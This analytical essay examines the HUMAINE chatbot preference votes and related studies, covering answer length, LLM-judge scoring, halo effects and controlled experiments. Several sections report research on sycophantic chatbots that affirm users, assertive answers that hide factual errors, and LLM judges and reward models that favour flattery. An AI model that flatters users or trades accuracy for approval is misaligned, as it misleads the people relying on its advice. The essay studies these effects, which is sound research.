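A model's place on the taste board also reflects things voters like other than substance, including speed and any charm that the three removed features don't capture. Verbose answers win slightly less often, so removing the effect of length slightly raises verbose models' scores. Prolific interprets a rise on the board as a sign that ordinary votes underrate a model's substance, but some of the rise could come from this length adjustment.

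### Why length does not win here

On the open voting sites, longer answers usually won more often, with odds ratios such as 1.28 in LMSYS and 1.40 in Miroyan and colleagues. In HUMAINE, the odds ratio was 0.96. The gap is too large to be due to chance, and it has three main explanations.

The most likely explanation is that HUMAINE measured something other than length. The open sites counted tokens or words, whereas Prolific describes all fourteen features as scores from a language model and labels this one "verbosity (length)". "Verbose" usually means using more words than needed, so a language model asked about verbosity might give a long, thorough answer a low score and a short, repetitive one a high score. In that case, the odds ratio would show that voters dislike padding, and they could still prefer longer answers that contain more.

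Another figure in the June report supports this. Only about 15% of winners were "the wordier answer". If a program had counted the words, one answer would have been longer in nearly every pair, and with an odds ratio of 0.94 the longer one would have won almost half the time. The 15% share makes sense if the two answers in most pairs were equally wordy, as they often would be on a coarse scale. For example, if the wordier answer won 15% of the votes and lost 17%, and the answers were equally wordy in the other 68%, the odds ratio per SD would be about 0.93. A program that counted words but ignored small differences could produce the same share, so this is not proof.

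The correlation of −0.02 between verbosity and goal achievement fits the same explanation. Answers that cover more of what the user asked tend to be longer, so word count would probably correlate positively with substance. Participants also distinguished depth from verbosity in their comments. Prolific found that people praised the depth of models that write at length and complained about their "walls of text", sometimes about the same model. Anthropic's Claude models rose more than ten places in the ranking in the generation that dropped the padding, although they also improved in substance.

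A second explanation is that HUMAINE's conversations are longer. Over six turns, a participant may have to read several thousand words, and longer answers could become less appealing. On Compar:IA, extra length helped less when both answers were already long, but it still raised the odds of winning in conversations of more than one turn. Longer conversations could therefore bring the odds ratio for length down towards 1, but probably not below it.

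A third possibility is that the voters differ. HUMAINE's participants are paid members of the general population and may want to finish quickly, while Arena's visitors choose to be there. The HUMAINE panel also asks mostly for information. Length matters less when people want to look up a fact, but Miroyan and colleagues' odds ratio for such votes was still well above HUMAINE's. Differences in age or ethnicity probably don't explain much, because demographics had little effect on how people judged. Enthusiasm for chatbots could matter more, but the demographic categories don't measure it.

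Prolific could easily test the first explanation by counting the words in its 49,383 scored votes and repeating the regression. If the odds ratio for word count were well above 1, that would mostly resolve the conflict with the open sites and undercut the report's advice that developers need not worry about length. Only Prolific can run this test, because the conversations are not public.

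## Whether machine-scored features measure what they name

The odds ratios for substance, engagement and grounding depend on scores that a language model assigned. If those scores partly measure something else, the odds ratios do too, and collecting more votes would not correct this.

### HUMAINE's published judge

Petrova and colleagues published the full prompt for their judge, OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The judge reads the whole transcript, writes a short justification for each of four scores, and then gives all four scores on a scale from 1 to 5. The prompt instructs it to grade strictly and use the whole scale, but it mostly didn't. It gave 92.6% of conversations a 4 or 5 for goal achievement and 94.8% a 3 or 4 for user engagement.

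Scores this bunched produce many ties. Given the mean of 4.32 for goal achievement, between 39% and 54% of conversations must have scored 5, and most of the rest 4. If the two scores in a comparison were unrelated, they would be equal about 44% of the time. They are probably equal more often, because both models answered the same person's questions. When the scores are equal, the substance contrast is zero, and the vote gives almost no information about substance.

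About three quarters of the remaining comparisons would be a 4 against a 5. Under the rubric, a model scores 4 if it fully met the user's goal and 5 if it did more than the user asked. What Prolific calls substance may therefore mostly measure whether one model went beyond the request, and only occasionally whether one failed. These figures come from the paper on 28 models. Prolific doesn't name the judge behind its June 2026 report, so the judge and the scale may have changed.

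The engagement score almost certainly changed. The published scale rates the user's involvement, which is the same in both conversations, so a consistent judge would give both the same score in every vote. Scores that never differ can't produce the odds ratio of 1.31 that Prolific reports for "genuine engagement". If Prolific reused the old scale, the differences could only come from the judge's errors or its bias toward one model's replies.

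The June report says only that genuine engagement differs from agreeableness and that reasoning models lack it. It also uses "engaged" in a third sense, for participants who write long comments. Without the rubric, a developer can't tell whether the odds ratio is a reason to make a chatbot ask more questions, sound more enthusiastic or follow the user's lead more closely.

### Scores that contain the user's reaction

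Suppose that after the first exchange the baker writes, "Great, I'll give it eight hours," and both models receive this message. In Answer A's transcript, the baker is accepting the model's advice. Answer B listed ten causes and never mentioned eight hours, so in its transcript the baker seems to have found the solution alone. A judge who reads both transcripts will reasonably score A higher on goal achievement. But the baker's message already showed a preference for A, so the score predicts the vote partly because it reflects that preference.

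The rubric for goal achievement makes this more likely, because it gives the lowest score to conversations in which the user "is explicit about failure or abandons" and a 3 to those in which the user still needs a follow-up. Thanks or complaints that apply to both models raise or lower both scores and cancel out in the contrast, but messages that respond to only one model don't. A model-strength control can't remove this leak either, because the leak depends on what happened in each conversation.

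The leak would inflate the odds ratio for substance. It would probably affect the verbosity score less, because a judge can score verbosity from the model's words alone. The leak could therefore also distort the comparison between features. Prolific could test for it by having the judge score only each model's first reply, written before the user had reacted to anything. This would ignore most of a typical six-turn conversation, but if the odds ratio for substance stayed about as high, leakage would be an unlikely explanation for it.

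### One impression behind several scores

People who like something overall tend to rate all its qualities highly, which psychologists call a halo effect. HUMAINE's participants seem to do this. Prolific ran a factor analysis, which looks for common causes behind several ratings, and found that a single factor explains 65% of the variance in the five ratings each participant gives. In the pilot study by Petrova and colleagues, the estimated correlation between ratings of task effectiveness and reasoning was 1.006, just above the possible maximum of 1.

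The halo effect is only partial. Prolific examined 48,864 decisive votes and found that in about 17% of them, the participant preferred the losing model on at least one aspect.

A language model may form an overall impression too. GPT-4.1 produces all four scores in one response, so what it writes about the user's goal can influence what it writes about engagement. Asking for reasons before scores, as Petrova and colleagues do, may make each score more considered but doesn't make the scores independent. In *Feedback Forensics*, Findeis, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) had a language model label which of two answers showed more of a trait. It tended to label the same answers more factually correct, better formatted, longer and more confident. Findeis and colleagues think these associations are often real but that the model may exaggerate them.

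A halo can make a feature appear to win votes even when voters don't care about it. Suppose voters reward substance but not grounding, and one SD of true substance adds 0.40 to the log-odds of winning. Because of a halo, the judge's grounding scores correlate at 0.5 with true substance. Without a control for substance, the grounding score will then have an odds ratio of about 1.22 per SD. Controlling for a perfect substance score would lower this to 1, but controlling for a judge's score with a reliability of 0.6 would lower it only to about 1.10. An effect that survives Prolific's control for substance can therefore be entirely spurious.

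HUMAINE's correlations suggest a weaker halo effect than this. The judge's scores for sycophancy and verbosity are almost unrelated to its scores for goal achievement, which would be surprising if one impression dominated all of them. The odds ratio for grounding also falls from 1.21 to 1.17 with the control, a smaller drop than in the example. But this is only modest reassurance, because the bunching of the goal scores could also explain the low correlations.

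### The limit at 66%

If the features captured most of what people like, they should predict most of the votes. Prolific trained predictors on length, structure, hedging, sycophancy and the judge's quality scores, and they were right about 66% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A version that first predicted ratings of the four aspects and then combined them did no better. Sentence embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, reached only 59%. Asking a language model to read both conversations and choose a winner changed accuracy by about one percentage point, even when the prompt included the participant's past reasoning.

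The odds ratios can be right even though accuracy is low. A feature with an odds ratio of 1.28 per SD would, by itself, predict the winner only about 55% of the time. It is also hard to tell how much of the 66% accuracy comes from the features, because Prolific doesn't report the accuracy of a predictor that used only which models were competing. If the strength differences between paired models had an SD of 0.5, that baseline would be about 60%.

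Prolific calls the 66% limit a "hard wall" but doesn't claim that the other 34% of votes are noise. Its planned study, in which the same people judge the same comparisons twice, could help settle whether they are. If no predictor could ever beat 66%, people would repeat their choices between 55% and 66% of the time. The rate would be 55% if every vote had a 66% chance of going one way, and 66% if 32% of votes were certain and the rest were coin tosses. A repeat rate clearly above 66% would mean that the choices contain information the predictors have missed, unless participants remembered their first answers.

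Prolific doesn't mention training a reward model, an obvious alternative in which a language model is adjusted on the votes using the full text. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) compared such models with predictors based on embeddings. It used AUC, the chance that a predictor gives a higher score to a random vote that answer A won than to a random vote that A lost, so 0.5 is guessing. On Arena's votes, the reward model (0.716) barely beat the embeddings (0.712). On HH-RLHF, votes that Anthropic gathered to train its chatbots, the reward model reached 0.789 and the embeddings 0.647. Prolific's failure with features and embeddings is therefore weak evidence that the conversations contain nothing more that predicts votes.

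Still, 66% is not unusually low. On Community Alignment, the largest dataset Movva and colleagues studied, the best reward model predicted the winner 68.6% of the time, and a model more than twice its size was right 68.7% of the time.

### Explanations that failed a blind test

Prolific also tried to find features it hadn't thought of. It showed a language model which conversation had won, asked it to explain the choice, and distilled the explanations into features such as personalising the answer, citing named sources and committing to a recommendation. A model then scored the conversations for these features without knowing which had won. Adding these scores made prediction 1.4 points worse.

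Prolific concludes that the explanations were rationalisations. A model that is told the winner can always name something good about it. Useless features can lower accuracy because the predictor fits chance patterns in them that don't recur in new votes.

This result is in tension with two other statements in the report. Prolific suggests that close votes depend on whether an answer was grounded in the user's situation and whether it committed to a recommendation, which are nearly the same features that failed the blind test. It also counts grounding as a component of quality.

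Both results can be true, because a small effect barely changes accuracy. If a predictor is already right 66% of the time, adding an independent feature with an odds ratio of 1.17 raises its accuracy by only about 0.2 points. That effect is easy to detect in 49,383 votes, but it is too small to offset much of the accuracy lost when useless features are added with it. Even so, the blind test doesn't support Prolific's account of what decides close votes. The report also doesn't say whether the grounding scores behind the odds ratio came from the same blind scoring.

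### Why 65% does not explain 66%

The closeness of the 65% factor to the 66% limit is very probably a coincidence, because the first is a share of variance and the second is a level of accuracy. Prolific says the match is "probably not a coincidence" and sees the factor as corroboration of the limit. It argues that if most of what a participant records is one overall judgement, a predictor can at best recover that judgement, so the judgement's share of the variance is a natural ceiling on accuracy.

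A share of variance starts at 0% when two quantities are unrelated, whereas accuracy between two options starts at 50%. Suppose a predictor recovered the common factor perfectly, and the factor explained 65% of the variance in how strongly a participant favoured one model. The correlation between them would be √0.65, or 0.81. If both followed a normal distribution, the predictor would name the right winner with probability

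1/2 + arcsin(0.81)/π

which is about 80%. Run backwards, the same formula turns an accuracy of 66% into a shared variance of only 23%.

The factor also comes entirely from the ratings. If each participant answered all five questions the same way, one factor would explain 100% of the variance, but the answers could still be impossible to predict from the conversations. Adding an unrelated question, such as one about the colour of the screen, would lower the factor's share without making the overall pick harder to predict. The 65% is good evidence of a halo in the ratings, but not of a limit on how well the overall pick can be predicted.

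### Features learned from the answers

Earlier studies mostly chose their features in advance. For example, Sharma and colleagues looked for sycophancy in 2023. Petrova and colleagues summarise *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences* (2024) as finding that people favour answers that share their stance and are less sensitive to errors. This approach can't reveal a preference that nobody thought to look for.

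Movva and colleagues derive the features from the answers, without using the vote results. They compute an embedding of each answer, subtract one from the other, and compress the difference into 32 features with a sparse autoencoder, a small neural network that learns to rebuild its input from a few active numbers. About four features are active for any pair. A feature's value is positive when answer A has more of it and negative when B does.

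At this point the features are only numbers. A language model names each one by describing what distinguishes the answers in five pairs where the feature has a large value. Another model uses the description to label 300 new pairs, and Movva and colleagues keep the description only if the labels correlate significantly with the feature. On average, about 20 of the 32 features pass.

A name can pass this test and still fit its feature loosely. The average correlation between labels and features was 0.33, which corresponds to 11% of the variance. That average may understate the fit, since it seems to include features that failed the test and the labels have only three values. Still, because the fit is loose, a statement such as "voters dislike refusals" is about a numerical feature for which "refusal" is the best short description. Movva and colleagues call the names a starting point and recommend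 reading the examples.

The last step is a logistic regression of the vote on one feature and the difference in word count, so the results are adjusted for length. They are not adjusted for which models wrote the answers. The table gives the change in the predicted win rate, in percentage points, when an answer has more of the feature:

| Votes | Feature | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Refuses the request | −31 |
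| Arena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with a violent or illegal request | −14 |
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM (contested topics) | Won't give a personal opinion | −14 |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 |
| Reddit (upvotes) | Uses slang or informal language | +7 |

The missing model control matters most for Arena, where models that format heavily may also be stronger. Differences between models can't explain the Community Alignment results, because one model wrote all the candidate answers. Answers that favored paragraphs over bullet points still did 48 points worse. This is some of the best observational evidence that structured answers don't win only because stronger models write them, although the structured answers may have been better in other ways.

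The sustainability feature does detect sustainability, but its name can mislead readers about why voters penalized it. They were probably rejecting irrelevant answers. The model had been told to write answers with diverse values, and it brought up sustainability when people asked for an elegant outfit or help building a website. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely reason for the penalty, since three quarters of the Community Alignment voters describe themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning.

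Movva and colleagues checked the features in several ways. Some voters in Community Alignment had explained their choices in writing, and 60.4% of the explanations mentioned at least one of the pair's four active features, while 33.3% mentioned at least one of four inactive features. In a harder test of the refusal feature, the team reversed the 1,000 Arena votes where it was strongest and trained a reward model on the result. The model's accuracy on a safety test rose from 8.9% to 46.2%, where guessing would give 25%, and its other abilities barely changed. The feature was evidently strongest on votes that rewarded unsafe answers.

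The same method also detects disagreement among voters that an average doesn't show. Voters in Community Alignment generally disliked paragraphs, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% preferred them to lists.

However, these features cover substance poorly. The researchers removed questions with objectively correct answers, such as mathematics and programming, partly because embeddings are unlikely to record whether an answer is right. On average, the features achieved 67% of the reward models' improvement over guessing, from 93% on Arena to 30% on HH-RLHF.

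### How much depends on the judge

Findeis and colleagues start from a list of 40 named traits instead. For each pair of answers, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash labels which one shows more of a trait, or marks the trait as not applicable. They compare these labels with the votes using a measure called strength, which is agreement beyond chance multiplied by the share of pairs to which the trait applies. For example, if one answer is clearly longer in 80% of pairs and voters choose the longer answer in 60% of those, agreement beyond chance is 0.2 and strength is 0.16. The method doesn't control for length or for which models wrote the answers.

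Two of the researchers also labelled 101 comparisons by hand, without seeing Gemini's labels. The last two columns of this table show how often two labellers chose the same answer when both thought the trait applied:

| Trait | Strength in Arena votes | Gemini and the researchers agree | The two researchers agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better structured formatting | 0.17 | 89% | 92% |
| More verbose | 0.16 | 95% | 89% |
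| More factually correct | 0.11 | 64% | 90% |
| More confident | 0.10 | 84% | 67% |

Gemini is about as good as a person at spotting length and formatting. For factual correctness, its scores match the researchers' judgments only 64% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The sample is small, but Gemini's factual correctness score, the third strongest trait in the Arena votes, may have little to do with correctness. Gemini could be responding to how well organised and assured an answer is, as a voter might. For confidence, the problem is in the human judgments, since the two researchers often disagreed.

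Changing the judge can also change the result. Findeis and colleagues had a second model, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, label the answers of ten chatbots, each compared with GPT-4o. The two judges ranked the chatbots similarly on most traits. But on a scale from −1 to 1, GPT-5.1's strength for casual language was 0.03 with Gemini as the judge and 0.63 with Claude. For "more actively engages with the user", switching judges changed the gap between Google's and OpenAI's chatbots by 0.39. Findeis and colleagues advise confirming any such difference with a judge from another company.

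Chevi, Inui and colleagues (2025), in *How Individual Traits and Language Styles Shape Preferences In Open-ended User-LLM Interaction*, used both judged and computed scores. They regressed votes from two Arena datasets and MultiPref on nine style features. They kept only single-turn questions whose two answers had similar meanings, which holds content roughly constant, but they did not control for length or model.

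"Richness" had the largest effect in both Arena datasets, raising the odds of winning by 89% in one and 68% in the other. (The study's text and table assign these figures to opposite datasets.) But richness is a count of nouns, adjectives and conjunctions, and longer answers have more of all three, so the result probably reflects the familiar preference for length. Figurative language raised the odds by 58% in one Arena dataset, but its average score was 1.01 on a scale that starts at 1, so the estimate depends on a small number of answers.

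The studies disagree most about engagement. Findeis and colleagues found that ending with a follow-up question slightly lowered an answer's chances on Arena, with a strength of −0.03. Movva and colleagues found that giving advice directly instead of asking a clarifying question raised the predicted win rate in HH-RLHF by 7 points. Chevi and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini score answers for "interactiveness", which raised the odds of winning by 20% in MultiPref but had no clear effect in either Arena dataset.

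HUMAINE's participants seem to reward engagement more consistently, perhaps because their conversations are longer. Over six turns, the user can answer a model's question and the model can use the reply, whereas a question at the end of a single answer can't help the voter before the vote. Alternatively, Prolific's engagement score may have little to do with questions. Prolific could help separate these explanations by counting the questions each model asked, which wouldn't require a judge.

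## Experiments that change one feature and hold the rest fixed

An analyst of existing votes can only guess why one answer was more flattering than the other. A better model may have written it, or the user may have said something that deserved praise. In an experiment, the researcher randomly chooses which answer contains the flattery. If the two answers are otherwise identical, neither the strength of the model nor the quality of the advice can explain why people prefer one.

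These experiments confirm that voters like structured answers. They also suggest that people penalize a chatbot for disagreeing with them more than they reward it for praising them.

### Designing a test for pairwise votes

The simplest design uses two copies of one answer. To test flattery, a researcher could copy the advice to let the baker's dough rise for eight hours and add "Your method is excellent" to one copy. Voters see both copies in random order and pick one. Because the same model wrote the advice, the strength difference is zero and the log-odds of a win for the flattering copy are β. If 530 of 1,000 voters pick that copy, its odds are 530 ÷ 470, or 1.13, and the researcher can estimate β from them without a regression.

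Small effects take many votes to detect. A feature with an odds ratio of 1.12, Prolific's within-model figure for sycophancy, wins 52.8% of otherwise even matches. A researcher would need about 2,500 votes for an 80% chance of detecting that effect. With 100 votes, the feature would have to win about 64% of matches for the same chance of detection.

Voters rarely see the same answer twice, and when they do, their attention goes to whatever differs. A more natural test uses answers from two different models and adds praise to one at random, so that flattery is unrelated to model strength. In a conjoint experiment, researchers randomise several features independently, such as praise, headings and a closing question, and estimate the effect of each from the same votes. The method suits chatbot answers well, but such studies of them are hard to find. The formatting experiment that Zilinskas and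 colleagues call for could be simpler and test each kind of formatting separately. This would probably lose little, because they found little sign in their votes that one kind changes the effect of another.

Randomising two features can also separate the effect of having citations from the effect of their relevance. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses* (2025), participants asked any question and received an answer with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got the real citations, while others got links that belonged to earlier participants' questions. The same design with votes as the outcome could test whether people reward irrelevant citations, as Miroyan and colleagues' data suggest.

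### Edits that change more than one thing

Adding praise to the baker's answer also makes it longer. If the flattering copy loses, voters may have disliked either the praise or the extra words. The researcher could add a neutral sentence of equal length to the other copy, but the experiment would then compare praise with padding.

Instructions to a chatbot can have larger side effects. When Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, told models to answer cautiously and with uncertainty, the share of refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%. Some features also have several components. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) divides sycophancy into uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. In an experiment with high- and low-sycophancy chatbots, participants' ratings of the two differed by 2.17 SDs for uncritical agreement but only 0.46 SDs for excitement.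 A study of two chatbots that differed mainly in excitement might reach a different conclusion about "sycophancy".

A language model asked to change one feature of an answer may also fix its grammar or drop a detail. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) therefore rewrites each answer twice. The first rewrite adds the feature, and the second removes it from the first. Voters see only the two rewrites. Because the same model produced both, the changes it tends to make in any edit largely cancel out. Side effects of the feature itself remain, such as the length that praise adds.

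The second rewrite can also exaggerate the contrast. For jargon, the first instruction is to use advanced terminology and the second is to use language that a non-expert can easily understand, so voters compare an unusually technical answer with an unusually plain one.

### Length, structure, jargon and flattery in matched pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues made 100 pairs of answers for each of five features. For length, structure and jargon, they used one-sentence questions from Chatbot Arena. For flattery, they generated questions that express an opinion, such as one suggesting that modern art is lazy compared with classical techniques. Three participants recruited through Prolific judged each pair, and the majority decided the winner. The researchers also gave the pairs to four reward models, which developers use to score answers during training.

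| Feature added | People chose it | 95% interval | Reward models chose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | about 90% | 82% to 94% | 89.5% |
| Flattery | about 50% | 40% to 60% | slightly less often than people |
| Length | 33.7% | 25% to 44% | 60.1% |
| Jargon | 20.9% | 14% to 30% | 47.5% |

(Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the human preference for structure as equal to the reward models', which gives the figure of about 90%. The intervals assume that the percentages refer to the 85 to 95 pairs per feature with a clear majority.)

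A majority of three exaggerates individual preferences. If each person had an 80% chance of choosing the structured answer, the majority would choose it in 90% of pairs. By the same calculation, individuals chose the longer answer about 39% of the time and the one with more jargon about 30% of the time. These individual rates are comparable to ordinary votes.

The result for structure is good evidence that presentation itself wins votes. Both versions came from the same answer, and individuals preferred the structured one by about four to one. However, the instruction was to make the answer "more structured", which could also mean putting its points in a better order. An experiment that added only bold text and bullet points might find a smaller effect. The published appendix also gives the same instruction for removing structure as for removing agreeable language. This is probably a copying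 error, since the paper's example of a structured and unstructured pair contrasts a list with prose.

Participants in the experiment disliked longer answers, while longer answers tend to win on the open voting sites. The instruction asked for a longer answer with nothing else changed, so the added words were mostly padding. Participants' dislike of them supports the idea that longer answers win on Arena because they usually contain more, and that HUMAINE's verbosity score detects padding. Differences between voters could still contribute, because these participants also came from Prolific and may also have wanted to finish quickly. The type of question is unlikely to explain the reversal, because they were judging answers to Arena questions.

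The result for jargon also reverses outside the experiment. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from Skywork, a collection of preference data used to train reward models. When only one answer contained jargon, it won 54.4% of the time. Experts often use technical terms because they know more, but the experiment added the terms without adding knowledge. The rewrites could also be more extreme than most ordinary answers, as in one example that describes healthy blood pressure as "hemodynamic homeostasis". For structure, the Skywork figure was 65.5%, lower than in the experiment but in the same direction.

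Flattery produced an even split, but the test was too small to contradict HUMAINE. If the flattering version was two SDs more flattering than the other, and each SD multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.12, individuals would choose it 55.6% of the time. A majority of three would then choose it in about 58% of pairs, which is still inside the interval.

The even split could also hide disagreement. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured agreement by counting a unanimous pair as 1 and a two-to-one pair as 2/3. Three coin tosses would score 75% on average, and participants' agreement on flattery was 74.1%. Either most people were indifferent, or some liked the flattery while others disliked it. Researchers would need many votes from each person to distinguish these explanations, and this study allowed at most three.

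Language models acting as judges chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, far more often than people did. A researcher who uses such a judge in place of voters could wrongly conclude that people strongly prefer flattery, even though they are evenly divided.

### Chatbots that take the user's side

Researchers have studied sycophancy more thoroughly by asking people to rate one chatbot than by asking them to choose between two. The largest set of results on personal advice comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026, *Science*), which reports three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in total. An earlier preprint (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reported two of them.

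In the two reading experiments, participants imagined being in one of four conflicts based on Reddit posts. Reddit users had judged the person who posted to be in the wrong. Each participant read one reply, which either affirmed that person's behaviour or agreed with the Reddit verdict. In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict from their own lives and discussed it with an affirming or a critical chatbot for eight turns. The table shows how much higher or lower the affirming group scored on scales from 1 to 7:

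| Outcome | First reading experiment (804 people) | Second reading experiment (801 people) | Live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the response | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Willingness to return | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Belief in being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

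People rated the affirming replies as better, although those replies made them more certain of a position that most outsiders rejected. Participants in the reading experiments also wrote letters to the other person in the conflict. Of the letters written after a critical reply, 75% apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those written after an affirming one.

The affirming replies probably didn't earn their higher ratings by giving better advice, because the critical replies matched the outside consensus. But the experiments compared agreement with disapproval, so they don't isolate the effect of flattery. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral group, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. The affirming replies were also less likely to mention the other person's perspective, so they differed in content as well as attitude.

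Cheng and colleagues also varied tone. In the first reading experiment, half the participants read a warm, human-like version of the reply and half read a neutral one. Warmth had no significant effect on quality ratings. In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had, although the text was identical. The human label raised quality ratings by 0.64 points, about as much as affirmation did. People who compare two chatbots know that both answers come from machines, so this effect shouldn't influence their votes.

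### Agreement beyond the usual level

Other experiments suggest that making a chatbot more sycophantic than normal gives it no advantage. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, randomly assigned people to one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: an objective version told to put accuracy before agreement, the default, a gently sycophantic version and a strongly sycophantic one. In one study, 200 people discussed three policy questions with their chatbot. In the other, 198 people got feedback on two emails they had written.

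Participants rated the objective chatbot as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. They rated neither sycophantic version significantly higher than the default, but with only about 50 people per version in each study, Naveed and Fain could easily have missed a modest preference for extra flattery. The versions did behave very differently. When a simulated user repeatedly disputed correct answers, the objective version was right 81.9% of the time, the default 59.6% and the strongly sycophantic version 8.7%. The objective version's low ratings don't show that people dislike accuracy, because a person discussing a four-day working week can easily see that the chatbot disagrees but has little opportunity to learn how reliable it is.

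Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) found in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* that making a chatbot more sycophantic made it less popular. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger, and first stated which way they were leaning. They then talked to a default chatbot, talked to a more sycophantic one or decided without a chatbot. The default chatbot was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument if it supported the participant's leaning. For the sycophantic version, this gap was 59 points. Participants found the sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable (p < 0.01 for both). They were also somewhat less willing to use it again when this choice had real consequences, though the evidence for this is weaker (p < 0.10).

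The three sets of results are mostly consistent because ordinary chatbots already agree with their users a great deal. Cheng and colleagues' affirming chatbot endorsed people's actions about as often as commercial models do, so their study compared ordinary agreement with criticism. Ordinary agreement won, as it did against the objective version in Naveed and Fain's study. Conlon and Schwardmann compared ordinary agreement with much more of it, and the extra agreement lost. They suggest that current models may already be close to the level of validation users like best. But the tasks also differ, and people may welcome more support in a quarrel with a friend than in an investment decision.

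If the reward levels off, a single odds ratio per SD, such as Prolific's 1.12, is misleading. A model could gain more than that by moving from criticism to ordinary agreement, and then gain nothing or lose ground beyond that point. Prolific could check this by estimating the odds ratio separately for pairs in which both answers already flatter.

The effects on judgement can also be reconciled, because an ordinary chatbot could correct people less than a critical one does and still be better than no advice. Talking to Conlon and Schwardmann's default chatbot moved people away from their initial leaning by 0.22 SDs, compared with deciding alone. Cheng and colleagues had no group without a chatbot, so their results show only that affirmation leaves people more convinced than criticism does.

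### Confident answers

The experiment by Hosking and colleagues is older and used models that are now obsolete, but it shows how tone can hide mistakes. They gave five models hidden instructions to sound more or less assertive, or to use simpler or more complex language. One group of paid participants rated the answers' overall quality from 1 to 5, and another marked errors. The researchers then checked a sample of 300 answers themselves. The table shows the share of answers with factual errors, leaving out refusals:

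| Instruction | Found by participants | Found by the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Sound cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Sound authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The assertive answers contained the most errors, but participants found the fewest in them. The figures are imprecise because the 300 answers were split among five kinds of instruction, or about 60 each. Even so, participants missed far more errors in the assertive answers than in the cautious ones. The assertive instruction also raised quality ratings slightly, and the cautious one produced the lowest ratings.

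This result points in the same direction as HUMAINE, where better-calibrated answers won less often. It also makes it more plausible that voters there preferred confident answers partly because they didn't notice the mistakes, and not only because they wanted a clear recommendation. The effect sizes aren't comparable, because Hosking and colleagues collected ratings instead of votes.

### From ratings to choices

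A difference in ratings can be roughly converted into something like a win rate. In Cheng and colleagues' live chat, participants rated the affirming chatbot's quality 0.46 points higher than the critical chatbot's, with a 95% interval of 0.27 to 0.66. With 800 participants, that interval implies that individual ratings had an SD of about 1.4 points, so the difference was about a third of an SD. If the ratings followed a normal distribution, a random person from the affirming group would give a higher rating than a random person from the critical group about 59% of the time.

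That is not the share of people who would pick the affirming chatbot after seeing both, and a side-by-side vote could make the preference stronger or weaker. Someone who talks only to a critical chatbot may blame the bad news on the situation. If the same person also saw an affirming reply, they could decide that the critical one is unfair, or realise that the affirming one is just being nice.

In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), novices each solved technical problems with two chatbots that differed in sycophancy, without voting between them. Most couldn't tell the response styles apart, and they rated both chatbots as equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable. People may need to see answers to the same question side by side before they notice sycophancy, at least in technical work.

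### Substance, engagement and grounding

These experiments mostly test surface features, along with flattery and confidence. The closest test of substance is the vagueness condition in the study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, which compares a version of an answer that mentions many topics briefly with one that explains fewer points in detail. The judges mostly preferred the detailed version, while reward models chose the vague one about 61% of the time. However, the result is weak evidence of how ordinary voters weigh substance, because the questions were about language-processing research and the judges were the researchers themselves, who knew what they were testing.

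None of the experiments isolates engagement or grounding. A grounding test would be fairly easy. Both copies of the answer could recommend eight hours, but only one would mention the baker's kitchen, explaining that four hours is short at 17 °C. A neutral clause in the other could keep the lengths equal. If this edit raised Prolific's grounding score by one SD, the score's odds ratio of 1.21 would predict a win rate of 54.8%, and about 850 votes would give an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

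Engagement is harder to test because a chatbot's question changes what the user writes next. Sending that reply to both chatbots, as HUMAINE does, can put the one that didn't ask at a disadvantage. Researchers could avoid this by having each participant hold two separate conversations with the same model, in random order, and instructing the model to ask questions in only one. The participant would then choose between the conversations. The user's messages would no longer be identical, but any difference the questions caused would be part of the effect.

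## What goes wrong when the pooled win rate becomes the target

A simple preference for flattery hardly matters in a ranking, because correcting for it moves most models by only a few places, but it can matter much more in training. Training on pairwise votes adjusts a chatbot many times towards whatever wins votes, and the votes don't indicate when it already flatters enough.

Prolific considers training on the pooled votes the main danger in its HUMAINE results. It warns that those votes make the advantage of sycophancy look more than twice its real size. The danger is real, but that figure is too high, and the size of the exaggeration also depends on where the pairs of answers come from.

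### What a win rate leaves out

Prolific sorted HUMAINE's decisive votes into three types by comparing each participant's overall pick with their verdicts on the four aspects of the conversation:

| Type of vote | Share | Pattern | Average use-again rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep | about 42% | No aspect favours the loser, and at most one is a tie | 4.52 |
| Focus | about 41% | Some aspects favour the winner and the rest are ties | 4.40 |
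| Flip | about 17% | At least one aspect favours the loser | 4.27 |

(The last column shows how likely participants were to use the winner again, on a scale from 1 to 5.)

A win rate counts every vote as one win. Suppose one baker finds Answer A clearer, more useful and more trustworthy than Answer B. Another baker admits that A solved the problem but picks B because it was friendlier. The data contain one win for each answer and don't show that the second baker had mixed feelings.

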